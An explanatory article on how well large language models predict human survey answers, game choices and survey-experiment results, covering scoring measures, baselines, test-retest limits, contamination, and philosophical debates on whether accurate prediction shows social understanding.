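# How well AI systems predict human behaviour, and what this shows about their social understanding

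## How a prediction about people is scored

Pollsters, economists, psychologists and insurers have long tried to predict what people will say and do. In the past few years, researchers have begun using large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to forecast survey answers, the results of experiments, choices in games played for money and, less often, events in people's lives. They disagree about how good the forecasts are and whether a good forecast means that the model represents anything of what people believe and want. Most of the evidence on both questions consists of scores, and a score of 70% can be excellent or worthless depending on the task.

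Suppose a survey asks whether people should need a police permit before they buy a gun. A researcher could ask a model to predict how Maria, a 50-year-old nurse from Ohio, will answer, or how a thousand American adults will answer on average. These two tasks differ in more than scale.

Suppose 600 of the thousand say yes and 400 say no. A model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right about 60% of individuals, but it forecasts that 100% of the group will say yes, which is 40 points too high. A second model predicts "yes" for a random 60% of the people. Its group forecast is perfect, but it is right about only 52% of individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 for correct yeses plus 0.4 × 0.4 for correct noes). Neither model uses any information about Maria, yet each scores reasonably well on one of the two tests. From here on, "individual-level prediction" means predicting how one particular person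 differs from others.

Accurate predictions of individuals don't guarantee an accurate group estimate either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased a group estimate by roughly 30%. The problem arises when the errors are correlated with something the researcher is studying. If a model makes one party's voters slightly too generous and the other's slightly too mean, few individual answers will be wrong, but the comparison between the parties will be. Forecasts of survey experiments risk the same problem because they predict treatment effects (the average difference in outcome between people shown different versions of something).

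### How a language model comes to give a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. To get a prediction about a person, researchers write a prompt that describes the person, states the question, lists the options by letter and stops where the chosen letter would come. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, those probabilities are its prediction. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) use this method to predict a person's survey answer from a description of them, a player's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, and a person's later survey answer from their earlier ones. Other researchers have the model write a single answer and count it as a guess.

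A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a described person would. The description may be a few demographic facts or the transcript of a long interview. A simulated respondent is a digital twin when the description comes from one real person's data and researchers check the output against that person's answers.

The kind of model matters too. A base model has learned only to predict the next word of text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, tends to narrow the spread of answers, so Ziems and colleagues chose 35 openly available base models for their comparison. Settling on one best answer works for arithmetic, but not for predicting responses to a question that splits the public 60 to 40. In the latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues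 (2024) prompted Claude Opus 5.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic, 200 times with no information about any person. On 83% of the questions, all 200 answers were the same. This illustrates how narrow the answers can get, but it doesn't show the cause, because the study had no base model for comparison.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on records of human answers. This changes what the score means, because a fine-tuned model may have been trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, while a prompted model gets only a description of Maria.

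### The measures

Accuracy is the share of answers that the model gets exactly right. It is easy to understand but crude. On a five-point scale, a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by four, and a correct answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%.

Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether predictions rise and fall with the truth. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the correlation across people on one item from the correlation across items within one person, and the two can differ greatly. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real stakes, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger. For simulated respondents built from demographics, the correlation within each person was 0.56, but the correlation across people within each game averaged only 0.04. As Park and colleagues explain,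 the first figure largely reflects knowing which games draw larger amounts from everybody, so only the second tests prediction at the individual level.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If three real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth, is 16 points. For a set of personality scores, Park and colleagues split this error into the overall level of a person's scores, the spread between high and low ones, and the pattern of which are high. Correlation within a person measures only the pattern. In their study, simulated respondents built from interviews had almost the same correlation as those built from surveys (0.83 and 0.82), but a larger mean absolute error (0.57 against 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5).

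Negative log-likelihood scores the probabilities themselves. It is the average, over all answers, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually chose, and lower is better. If Maria answers no, a model that gave "no" a probability of 49% scores 0.71 on that answer, and a model that gave it 1% scores 4.6, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best possible score is usually well above zero, because people are partly unpredictable. With our 600 yeses and 400 noes, and nothing known about the individuals, a 50–50 forecast scores 0.693 and the exactly correct 60–40 forecast scores 0.673. A small difference in score can therefore reflect a lot of knowledge about the group, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret on their own.

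When a system predicts how a group's answers are distributed, researchers score it by measuring the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. A common measure, the earth mover's distance, depends on how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two distributions match.

### Why raw accuracy needs a baseline

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy is a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, and hopeless for predicting the movement of the Earth. Survey questions differ in the same way. Here are two invented ones:

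| Question | Most common answer | Model's accuracy | Same answer when asked again | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you stood trial in the past year? | 95% | 94% | 97% | −50% |
| Which of these five issues matters most to you? | 30% | 48% | 70% | 45% |

The model with 94% has done worse than somebody who writes "no" on every form. The model with 48% has learned something. The first column of figures is the modal baseline, the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common answer. The column for repeated answers gives the test-retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their own answer when asked again later. The last column puts them together:

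share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

A model scores 0% if it does as well as the modal baseline and 100% if it agrees with people as closely as they agree with themselves. A negative score means it did worse than guessing the most common answer. For measures of error, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed.

This measure is related to what Fudenberg and colleagues call completeness, which is the reduction in error that a theory achieves over a naive rule, divided by the largest reduction anyone could achieve with the same information. They estimate that largest reduction from data in which many people faced the identical situation. No such data can exist for a single person, so for individuals test-retest agreement has to stand in for the best achievable score. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people value gambles, was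 95% complete despite a mean squared error of about 67, a figure that means little by itself. The best model they tried of how people make up "random" sequences was 24% complete. Completeness also changed with the choice of experiments, so a gap-closed figure from one set of questions may not apply to another.

Park and colleagues supply all the numbers needed to try the formula on real data. They used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Random guessing got 35% right, the modal baseline was 59.3%, and participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Simulated respondents built from demographics reached 60.4%, which closes about 5% of the gap. Those built from interviews and surveys together reached 72.8%, or about 67%. (Park and colleagues print 65%, because they start from the demographic version rather than the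 modal baseline.)

An older method divides the model's accuracy by the retest figure. Hullman and colleagues cite a ratio of 85% from an earlier version of Park's study. Because this method doesn't subtract a baseline, it makes every model look better. On the current numbers, the demographic version would be 76% as accurate as the participants themselves, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy beside the retest figure, which is clearer.

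The modal baseline isn't quite fair to the models, though, because it uses the sample's own answers to find the most common one, and a prompted model doesn't have those answers. When Park and colleagues instead took the most common answers from the public 2022 survey, the baseline scored 56.3% on the 132 questions for which they could do this.

### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person's own answers match on a retest. This is because a retest compares one noisy answer with another, while a good predictor needn't add noise of its own. Suppose a man says yes to the permit law 80% of the time when asked. Two of his answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts "yes" for him will be right 80% of the time.

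If two rounds of answers have a correlation of r, and only noise differs between the rounds, then even a perfect predictor of people's stable opinions can reach a correlation of no more than the square root of r. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) explains this limit for ratings of images. Because r is below 1, the limit is higher than r. For survey items with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76, which gives a maximum of about 0.87.

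They also report that their best simulated respondents scored 0.64 on those items as observed, and 0.74 after a standard correction for noise. The corrected figure should be compared with 1 rather than with the retest value of 0.76, because the correction has already removed the noise.

The benchmark also rises when people remember their earlier answers and falls when they change their minds. Because people may change their minds, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on reliability. The interval matters too, since two years leaves far more room for real change than two weeks. Park and colleagues compared their two-week correlations with published reliability estimates from survey waves two years apart, which are meant to separate error from real change. Their correlations were higher on 108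 of 131 items. They take this as a sign that there was little true change over the two weeks and that memory perhaps raised agreement, and conclude that their benchmark is, if anything, demanding.

Timing is also a problem. The simulated respondents drew on material from the first round and predicted answers from that same round, whereas a retest compares answers given two weeks apart. The best version's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% when it was scored against the second round instead. The benchmark is still the most useful one available for individuals, but scoring above it doesn't mean that a model can reproduce a person's answers better than that person can.

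### Held-out data and contamination

A score counts as prediction only if the model hadn't already seen the answer. Researchers therefore usually test a model on held-out data, which they keep from it while they build it. Fudenberg and colleagues split their data into ten parts, fit a model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Holding out some people tests whether a model can predict how new people will answer familiar questions. Holding out whole questions or experiments is usually a harder test.

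A survey question that nearly repeats an interview question can spoil the test, because the model only has to look up the answer. This would happen if an interviewer had asked Maria whether her mother worked and the survey then asked the same thing in other words. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for such overlap and dropped 27 survey questions. To predict a personality trait, they withheld every item belonging to that trait.

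With language models, the larger worry is contamination, which means that a test's answers, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A model may then reproduce a published result it has in effect memorised, and its score will overstate how well it would do on a new study. Group results are more likely to be contaminated than individual answers, because newspapers and journals print averages but hardly ever print what one named respondent said. Park's participants answered in mid-2024, well before the release of the model that simulated them, so the dates don't rule out contamination. However, the interviews have never been public, which makes contamination less likely.

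Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely check explicitly for contamination. They describe three ways to rule it out: training one's own model, using a model whose training data can be inspected, or studying only material that appeared after the model's training cut-off. The first two usually exclude the largest commercial models, which have tended to match human answers best. The makers of those models typically publish nothing about the training data beyond a cut-off date.

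A researcher with a narrower aim can also avoid the problem by defining a closed family of cases, such as every version of a money game with two to ten players and a given range of stakes. The researcher then draws cases from it at random, collects human answers to them and keeps some of those answers for the test. The resulting accuracy holds for that family even if the model has memorised part of it, but it is not a reason to expect the same accuracy in a different game.

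## What successful prediction can and cannot show about understanding

A model that beats the modal baseline on data it has never seen and comes close to the retest figure predicts well, but its scores don't show how it does so. It may be using cues in the wording, knowledge of how a group tends to behave, or a representation of what the person believes and wants. People who disagree about whether language models understand anyone mostly disagree about which of these explains the scores.

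### Three ways to be right about an umbrella

Maria hears a rain forecast on the radio just before she leaves for work. A language model predicts that she will take her umbrella, and she does.

A model that predicts someone will take an umbrella when rain is forecast could be relying on surface cues or recall. Texts that mention a rain forecast and somebody leaving the house often mention an umbrella soon afterwards, and language models learn such regularities in training. The training data may even have included a nearly identical story.

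Alternatively, the model could have relied on knowledge of groups. If 80% of commuters carry an umbrella when rain is forecast, predicting "she takes it" will be right four times in five. This knowledge can be detailed (nurses who walk from the bus stop may carry umbrellas more often than nurses who drive), but a model that relies on it is still treating Maria as a typical member of some group.

Or the model could have represented Maria's belief that it will rain and her desire to stay dry. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and using them to explain or predict action. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes competing accounts of how people do this. According to theory-theory, they apply something like a scientific theory of how minds work, while in simulation theory they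 ask what they would do themselves with the other person's beliefs and desires. The broader term "social modelling" means representing people's beliefs, aims, traits and circumstances in a way that guides predictions of what they will do.

The three explanations agree about the original story, and only start to disagree when the details change:

| What happens | Prediction from surface cues | Prediction from group habits | Prediction from her beliefs and wants |
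|---|---|---|---|
| Maria hears the rain forecast | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| The radio forecasts rain while she is in the shower, and the sky is blue | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| She hears the forecast but wants her son to have the umbrella | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

These are crude versions of the first two explanations. Adding a habit to the list, such as "people who haven't heard a forecast go by the sky", could get the second row right without mentioning beliefs. Real systems probably mix all three. Still, the table shows why a single accuracy figure is so uninformative, because all three will score about the same if most of the test cases look like the first row.

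### The case that prediction is strong evidence

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) starts by observing that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour well. If you throw a brick at somebody, you can easily predict that he will duck. It would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. The easy prediction uses what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do.

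Dennett thinks the method works because it picks out a real pattern. For him, a pattern exists if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it all. For example, 900 printed dots might alternate between blocks of ten black and ten white, with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits of information, while describing the blocks and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the shorter description saves nothing. Beliefs pass this test because attributing a few of them to Maria summarises a great deal of what she does.

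The argument so far is about Maria, and there are two ways we could extend it to the model. First, if attributing beliefs and desires is by far the most compact way to predict people across many situations, then a system with limited memory that succeeds across many situations probably uses them somehow. Second, we could take the intentional stance towards the model itself. If the best way to predict its output is to suppose that it thinks Maria expects rain, a follower of Dennett will see little left to ask about whether it "really" thinks so.

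That second step can look too easy. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) describes the view that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. By that standard, thermostats seem to qualify. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter rule, under which we can legitimately attribute beliefs only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat does only one thing, so there is nothing to unify. If we apply this rule to language models, range matters more than accuracy on any one task. A model that does moderately well on questions about umbrellas, broken promises and office politics has a better claim to having beliefs than one that does very well on a single questionnaire.

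Dennett's argument also gives limited support to group forecasts, because the patterns he has in mind are personal ones, such as a chess player's belief that she should get her queen out early. He contrasts these with statistical averages about what Democrats favour. Even predicting one person well may not settle what she believes. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the years, each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each treats the misses as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has her beliefs right. Two language models with equal scores could differ in the same way.

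### Look-up tables and the case against

The best-known argument that behaviour can't settle whether a system understands comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that anybody could type in an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with whatever the two parties have typed so far, and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers. He makes the same point with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play isn't evidence of his own ability, because the grandmasters chose the moves.

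Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. If he is right about conversation, the same applies to predicting people, since someone could in principle write down all the right predictions too.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. I think his answer works against that claim, but it does little to weaken the more modest claim that prediction is evidence of understanding, because we can't plausibly explain a real system's success by saying it works like a machine that can't exist.

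A lookup table for predicting survey answers would be small. Six age bands, two sexes, fifty states and five levels of education make 3,000 groups of Americans. Storing each group's most common answer to 150 questions takes 450,000 entries, which would easily fit on a phone. So the size of the table is a reason to doubt that a system succeeds by lookup in open-ended situations, but not on a fixed questionnaire with short descriptions of people.

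Block also describes a machine that, instead of using a table, computes the path of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It could handle conversations that nobody had foreseen, but Block thinks it still wouldn't be intelligent, because it would be doing physics in order to mimic you. This machine would predict Maria extremely well. A follower of Dennett could reply that the machine does contain her beliefs, as patterns in the simulated brain. I don't know how to settle that, but this case matters less here than the table, because nobody suspects language models of working this way.

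Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without thinking like a human. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but had very different mental machinery. His argument rules out only certain kinds of processing, so a critic who says that a language model "only predicts the next word" still has to show that the processing behind those words is one of those kinds.

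### Prediction without explanation

More recently, the cognitive scientists Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticised Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, they praise the dataset and the scale of the collaboration, but argue that Centaur is heading towards a general model of behaviour with no cognition in it.

Orr and colleagues mainly object that Centaur proposes no mechanisms. Any serious theory of memory rules out certain patterns, such as memories becoming more available as time passes, or people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce such patterns as readily as the real ones if it were trained on them. They also ask what we would have learned if its predictions had been poor. Centaur "isn't even wrong" in the sense that the fault could lie in the training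 data, the fine-tuning, the architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, none of which is a claim about the mind.

Critics also doubt Centaur's generality. Centaur only predicts the next piece of text, and it covers 160 experiments because people translated all of them into text. In one experiment, participants saw colours on a screen and pressed a button as fast as they could. Nobody has checked whether people behave the same way with the written version, so we don't know whether the model and the participants were doing the same task.

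The argument makes a good case that Centaur isn't a theory of cognition, but a much weaker case that Centaur represents nothing about the people it predicts. A bartender who can tell which customer is about to start a fight understands something about her customers, even though her skill isn't a theory of aggression. The point about impossible data also fails to show that Centaur represents nothing about people. What a model could have learned from false data doesn't show what it did learn from real data, just as a child's ability to learn any human language doesn't show that she failed to learn the one she speaks.

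Accurate prediction is poor evidence for any particular mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this criticism and points out that fine-tuning a model on human choices encourages human-level output.

Another reply is that a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, have used it to repeatedly refine an interpretable model of a specific task until that model predicted almost as well as Centaur. If this works widely, researchers could use a black-box model to measure how much they have left to explain, although the explanation itself would be in the simpler model.

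Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that predictive AI tools can give scientists what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the common belief that one understands how something works in more depth than one does. In their example, a scientist has an AI tool that predicts some phenomenon with 97% accuracy, and as a result she overestimates her own understanding of it. One version of this mistake is the prediction–explanation fallacy, in which researchers treat a model built for prediction as an explanation, even though the most accurate model may bear little relation to the process that generated the data.

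The economist Steve Bickley applies the warning to language models that forecast social science experiments. He says a persuasive forecast may reflect "sophisticated pattern-matching" rather than insight into the mechanisms behind people's behaviour. He may be right, but if Dennett is right that beliefs are themselves patterns, we need to know which patterns a model matches before we can say much about whether it understands people.

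The illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe is in the scientist's mind. It could arise even with a model that represents beliefs very well, because she can't see how the model does it. Their argument is therefore a reason not to confuse a good forecast with an explanation, but it leaves open what the model represents. They also worry that researchers may come to treat the questions that AI tools handle well as the only ones worth testing. Much of the work on predicting people uses written questions with a fixed list of answers, and success on these could make models look better at predicting people than they are.

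### What the chimpanzee dispute adds

Psychologists have been arguing about a similar problem since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff published *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videos of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach. She then chose between photographs, and usually picked the one that showed a solution. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the person wanted. Sceptics suggested that she had merely learned which objects go together, or that she picked what she would have done herself.

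Later experiments made the simplest of these explanations less plausible. In *Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Do and Do Not See* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000), a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for food, and the subordinate tended to go for the food that the dominant couldn't see.

But Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee Minds: Suspiciously Human?*, argued that experiments of this kind could never settle the question. Nobody observes a belief directly, so a mind-reader has to begin with behaviour. A chimpanzee might reason, "he is facing the food, so he sees it, so he will go for it", but it could reach the same prediction without the middle step. As long as seeing always comes with a visible sign, a chimpanzee that only reads behaviour will do just as well as one that reads minds, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

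One response is that attributing beliefs makes prediction simpler. Andrew Whiten (1996), in *When Does Smart Behaviour-Reading Become Mind-Reading?*, suggested that an animal reads minds when it links many cues to many actions through a single intermediate state. Suppose there are ten ways Maria could learn where her umbrella is and ten things she might do as a result. Linking each cue directly to each action would require 100 links, but linking them all through one intermediate state, "where Maria thinks the umbrella is", requires only 20. This argument is close to Dennett's point about efficient descriptions. It isn't decisive, because the intermediate state could be something like "the place Maria last faced while the umbrella was there", which is a summary of her behaviour rather than a belief.

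Povinelli and Vonk suggested a test that removes the visible sign. A chimpanzee first wears two visors that look equally opaque from outside, though only one is see-through. It then begs for food from two people, each wearing one of the visors. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it can only choose well by drawing on its own experience of seeing. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) ran a related test with barriers, in *Great Apes Use Self-Experience to Anticipate an Agent's Action in a False-Belief Test*. Apes that had found a barrier to be opaque anticipated that a person behind it would search in the wrong place for an object that had moved, while apes that had found a similar-looking barrier to be see-through did not. A sceptic can still write a rule that fits these results, but the rule now has to include what can be seen through which barrier, so it starts to look a lot like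 an idea of seeing.

Language models make the problem worse in one respect. Their training text contains many examples of people stating their beliefs and then acting on them, so a model can learn rules that connect the two. However, researchers can examine and change a model's internal workings, which they can hardly do with a chimpanzee.

We also risk holding machines to a higher standard than people. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) that people often predict each other without thinking about beliefs and desires. They rely instead on stereotypes, traits, past behaviour and the situation. You expect the bus driver to pull in at the stop because that's what bus drivers do, and you expect your unpunctual friend to be late because she always is. If Andrews is right, a model that predicts what Maria will do from the fact that she is a nurse is doing something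 people do all the time, and this counts as some social understanding. It is a limited kind, since it fails when Maria isn't a typical nurse or has an unusual reason for what she does. The remaining question is how much social understanding a given system has beyond this knowledge of groups.

### Four tests for the evidence

*Does the system tell individuals apart?* Maria's colleague Dan hates carrying things and would rather get wet. A system that predicts "takes the umbrella" for both of them may be relying only on how commuters usually behave. To pass this test, it has to predict what each person will do. A good score on other measures doesn't guarantee that it can, as the money games in Park and colleagues' study showed.

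A system that correctly predicts how two people's answers will differ must be using more than group averages. This doesn't show that it represents what either person believes, because a person's answers are correlated with each other, and the system can use some of them to predict the rest. An online bookshop can similarly distinguish its customers quite well by their past purchases, without representing their beliefs. Failure doesn't show that a system lacks social understanding either, because the descriptions it was given may not have contained anything that distinguishes the two people.

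Testing whether a system's predictions hold up when surface cues change takes two kinds of test. Researchers can alter the names, wording and setting but keep the situation the same, in which case the prediction should not change. They can also alter a small detail that matters, such as whether a character heard the radio, and the prediction should then change. A system that passes only the first test may be ignoring the details.

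Passing both is good evidence against recall and against crude cues in the wording. It also bears on one of Cuzzolin's practical reasons for wanting a theory of mind in machines. He thinks it might cope with rare situations where pattern recognition has few examples to go on, though he regards how it would do so as an open question. But a general rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them", can also transfer to new situations, whether the object is an umbrella, a key or a banana.

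*Does the system use an inferred mental state to predict action?* Suppose Maria's husband moves the umbrella from the hall to the car overnight. In one version of the story she watches him from the stairs, and in the other she is asleep. The umbrella ends up in the car both times, but the system should predict that she will go to the car for it in the first version and to the hall in the second. The story shouldn't say what she thinks, because the system has to infer that.

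A system shows explicit theory of mind if it can say that Maria thinks the umbrella is in the hall. It shows applied theory of mind if it uses this belief to predict that she will go to the hall. Researchers have to test both, because a system could identify her belief correctly and still predict that she will go to the car. Passing both tests shows that the system's predictions depend on what Maria could know. Povinelli and Vonk's objection still applies, because the rule that people look for things where they last saw them also gives the right answer. The evidence is stronger if the system also uses her belief to predict correctly what she will tell her son when he asks for the umbrella, and whether the empty hall stand will surprise her. It is stronger still if the system predicts her behaviour equally well when she learns from a note that the umbrella has been moved.

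To test whether a model's prediction depends on an internal record of Maria's belief, researchers can look for a pattern of activity inside the model that varies with where she thinks the umbrella is. A model can contain information that it never uses, so they then have to change the pattern from "hall" to "car", leave the story as it was, and check that the model now predicts she will go to the car. They should also check that it still gives the umbrella's real location correctly, or they may have changed its record of where the umbrella is rather than its record of her belief. Some researchers have looked for belief-tracking circuits in roughly this way.

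This test comes closest to meeting Block's demand because it examines the processing as well as the output. Passing would show that the model's prediction depends on something that functions like a record of Maria's belief, at least in stories of the kind tested. It wouldn't show that the model uses such a record when predicting real people, or that it also tracks Maria's wishes. Failing would be harder to interpret. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs have to be definite structures in the head, and on that view a model with no such structure has no beliefs about Maria. Dennett disagrees, and compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing conforms to without containing any statement of them. A model might likewise treat Maria as somebody with beliefs even if researchers can't find one place where it records those beliefs.

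## Forecasting the results of survey experiments

Researchers use survey experiments to find out what changes people's minds. They show a message to some people, chosen at random, and a different message or none to the rest, then ask everybody the same question. The treatment effect is the average difference between the two groups' answers. A model can forecast it without information about what distinguishes one person from another, but it needs some information about what persuades people in general.

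In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature*. The paper tested language models' forecasts against 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in all. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans in advance, which left them less room to select flattering results later.

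### From a prompt to a treatment effect

Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer as made-up participants. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article in the German newspaper *taz*, the model received each study's design and answer scales, along with each participant's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and general outlook.

Suppose an experiment tests whether a short message from a doctor makes people more willing to get a flu vaccine, with willingness rated from 0 to 100. To predict the result, researchers give an AI model the message and a profile, such as a 50-year-old nurse who votes Democratic, and ask it for her answer. They repeat this for other profiles, then run a second batch of prompts without the message. If the simulated answers average 64 with the message and 60 without it, the predicted treatment effect is 4 points. If the real participants averaged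 52 and 50, the true effect is 2 points.

In this example, the model's estimate for people who saw no message is 10 points too high, but most of that error disappears in the subtraction. A model can therefore be poor at estimating public opinion and still forecast experiments fairly well. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones on nearly 300 questions and found an average difference of 12 percentage points, even though the simulated respondents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had detailed profiles. Of the simulated respondents, 46% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 34% of the public. Only 3% said they had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of real people. Even errors this large don't affect the forecast of an experiment if they are the same with and without the message.

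A model can also simulate people's answers accurately but get the effects of an intervention wrong. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 11 interventions meant to change people's beliefs, support for policies and actions. The simulations reproduced the pattern of people's answers better than they reproduced the interventions' effects. Matching an ordinary poll is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will predict an experiment's results correctly.

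### How close the forecasts came

GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues from 2024, reported a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies. Those figures are based on an earlier archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants, so they are not the results of the *Nature* paper.

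The correlation remained high for the many studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. It also remained high when Ashokkumar and colleagues used well-known open-weight models. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just recalling the answers from its training data, though it could still have drawn on older studies of similar messages, as a well-read social scientist would.

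GPT-4 was also about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, which is a demanding comparison because averaging many forecasts cancels out much of the individual error. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier sign of this in a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The average forecast of 119 experts correlated with the real effects at 0.87, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In a second experiment, people recruited from a university made significantly better forecasts when they could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4.

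In the *Nature* paper, combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones also gave more accurate predictions than using either alone. This usually happens when two forecasters make partly different mistakes. For example, if their errors are equally large and correlate at 0.5, the typical error of their average is about 13% smaller than either one's. The gain suggests that GPT-4 and the human forecasters relied on somewhat different knowledge, or at least misused the same knowledge in different ways.

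GPT-4 predicted fairly well for all the demographic groups, though Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew Research Center also found smaller errors for white respondents (12.5 points on average) than for Black ones (15), but it found larger errors for Republicans (16) than for Democrats (14). The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a model could be wrong about what Republicans think and still predict how a message will affect them.

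### Fifteen harder studies

Ashokkumar and colleagues then repeated the test on 15 megastudies, with 606 effects in total. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, such as a dozen text messages that all encourage people to get vaccinated. The correlations were lower for these studies but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

One possible reason is that a forecaster can achieve a high correlation across many experiments just by knowing how effects differ between topics. Suppose three messages about an obscure farm subsidy move opinion by 8, 9 and 10 points, and three messages about abortion move it by 0, 1 and 2. A forecaster who knows only that people have firmer views on abortion might predict 9 points for every subsidy message and 1 point for every abortion message. These predictions have a 0.98 correlation with the true effects, even though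 the forecaster can't tell which of two messages on the same topic works better. Knowing how topics differ helps much less within a megastudy, because the interventions mostly share a topic.

It isn't clear how much of the main correlation comes from knowing on which topics people's answers are easy to shift. Either way, the megastudies are more relevant to a campaign that has already chosen its topic. The megastudies' results may also be weaker because they were field experiments, as taz describes them, and people's behaviour outside a survey depends on many things that a questionnaire leaves out. *The AI interviewer* cites a separate attempt to predict the results of 276 field experiments in economics, which was about 78% accurate. It is hard to tell whether that is good without knowing how often the most common result occurred.

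### Effects that come out twice too large

GPT-4's predicted effects were roughly twice as big as the real ones. The correlation ignores scale, so it can't reveal this. Here are three messages with invented effects, in points:

| Forecast | Message A | Message B | Message C | Correlation with the truth | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 2 | 4 | | |
| Model | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
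| No message does anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 2.3 |
| Model's forecasts, halved | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

The model ranks the messages perfectly, but its average error is as large as if it had predicted that no message would have any effect. Halving its forecasts removes the error completely in this example, and researchers can estimate such a correction from past experiments. The correction will work less well if the model exaggerates some kinds of effect more than others.

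The exaggeration matters most to researchers who are deciding how many people to recruit. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 610 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 points, and about 2,450 per group for an effect of 2 points. If the forecast is 4 points and the real effect is 2, a team that trusts the forecast will recruit a quarter of the people it needs and have about a 29% chance of detecting the effect.

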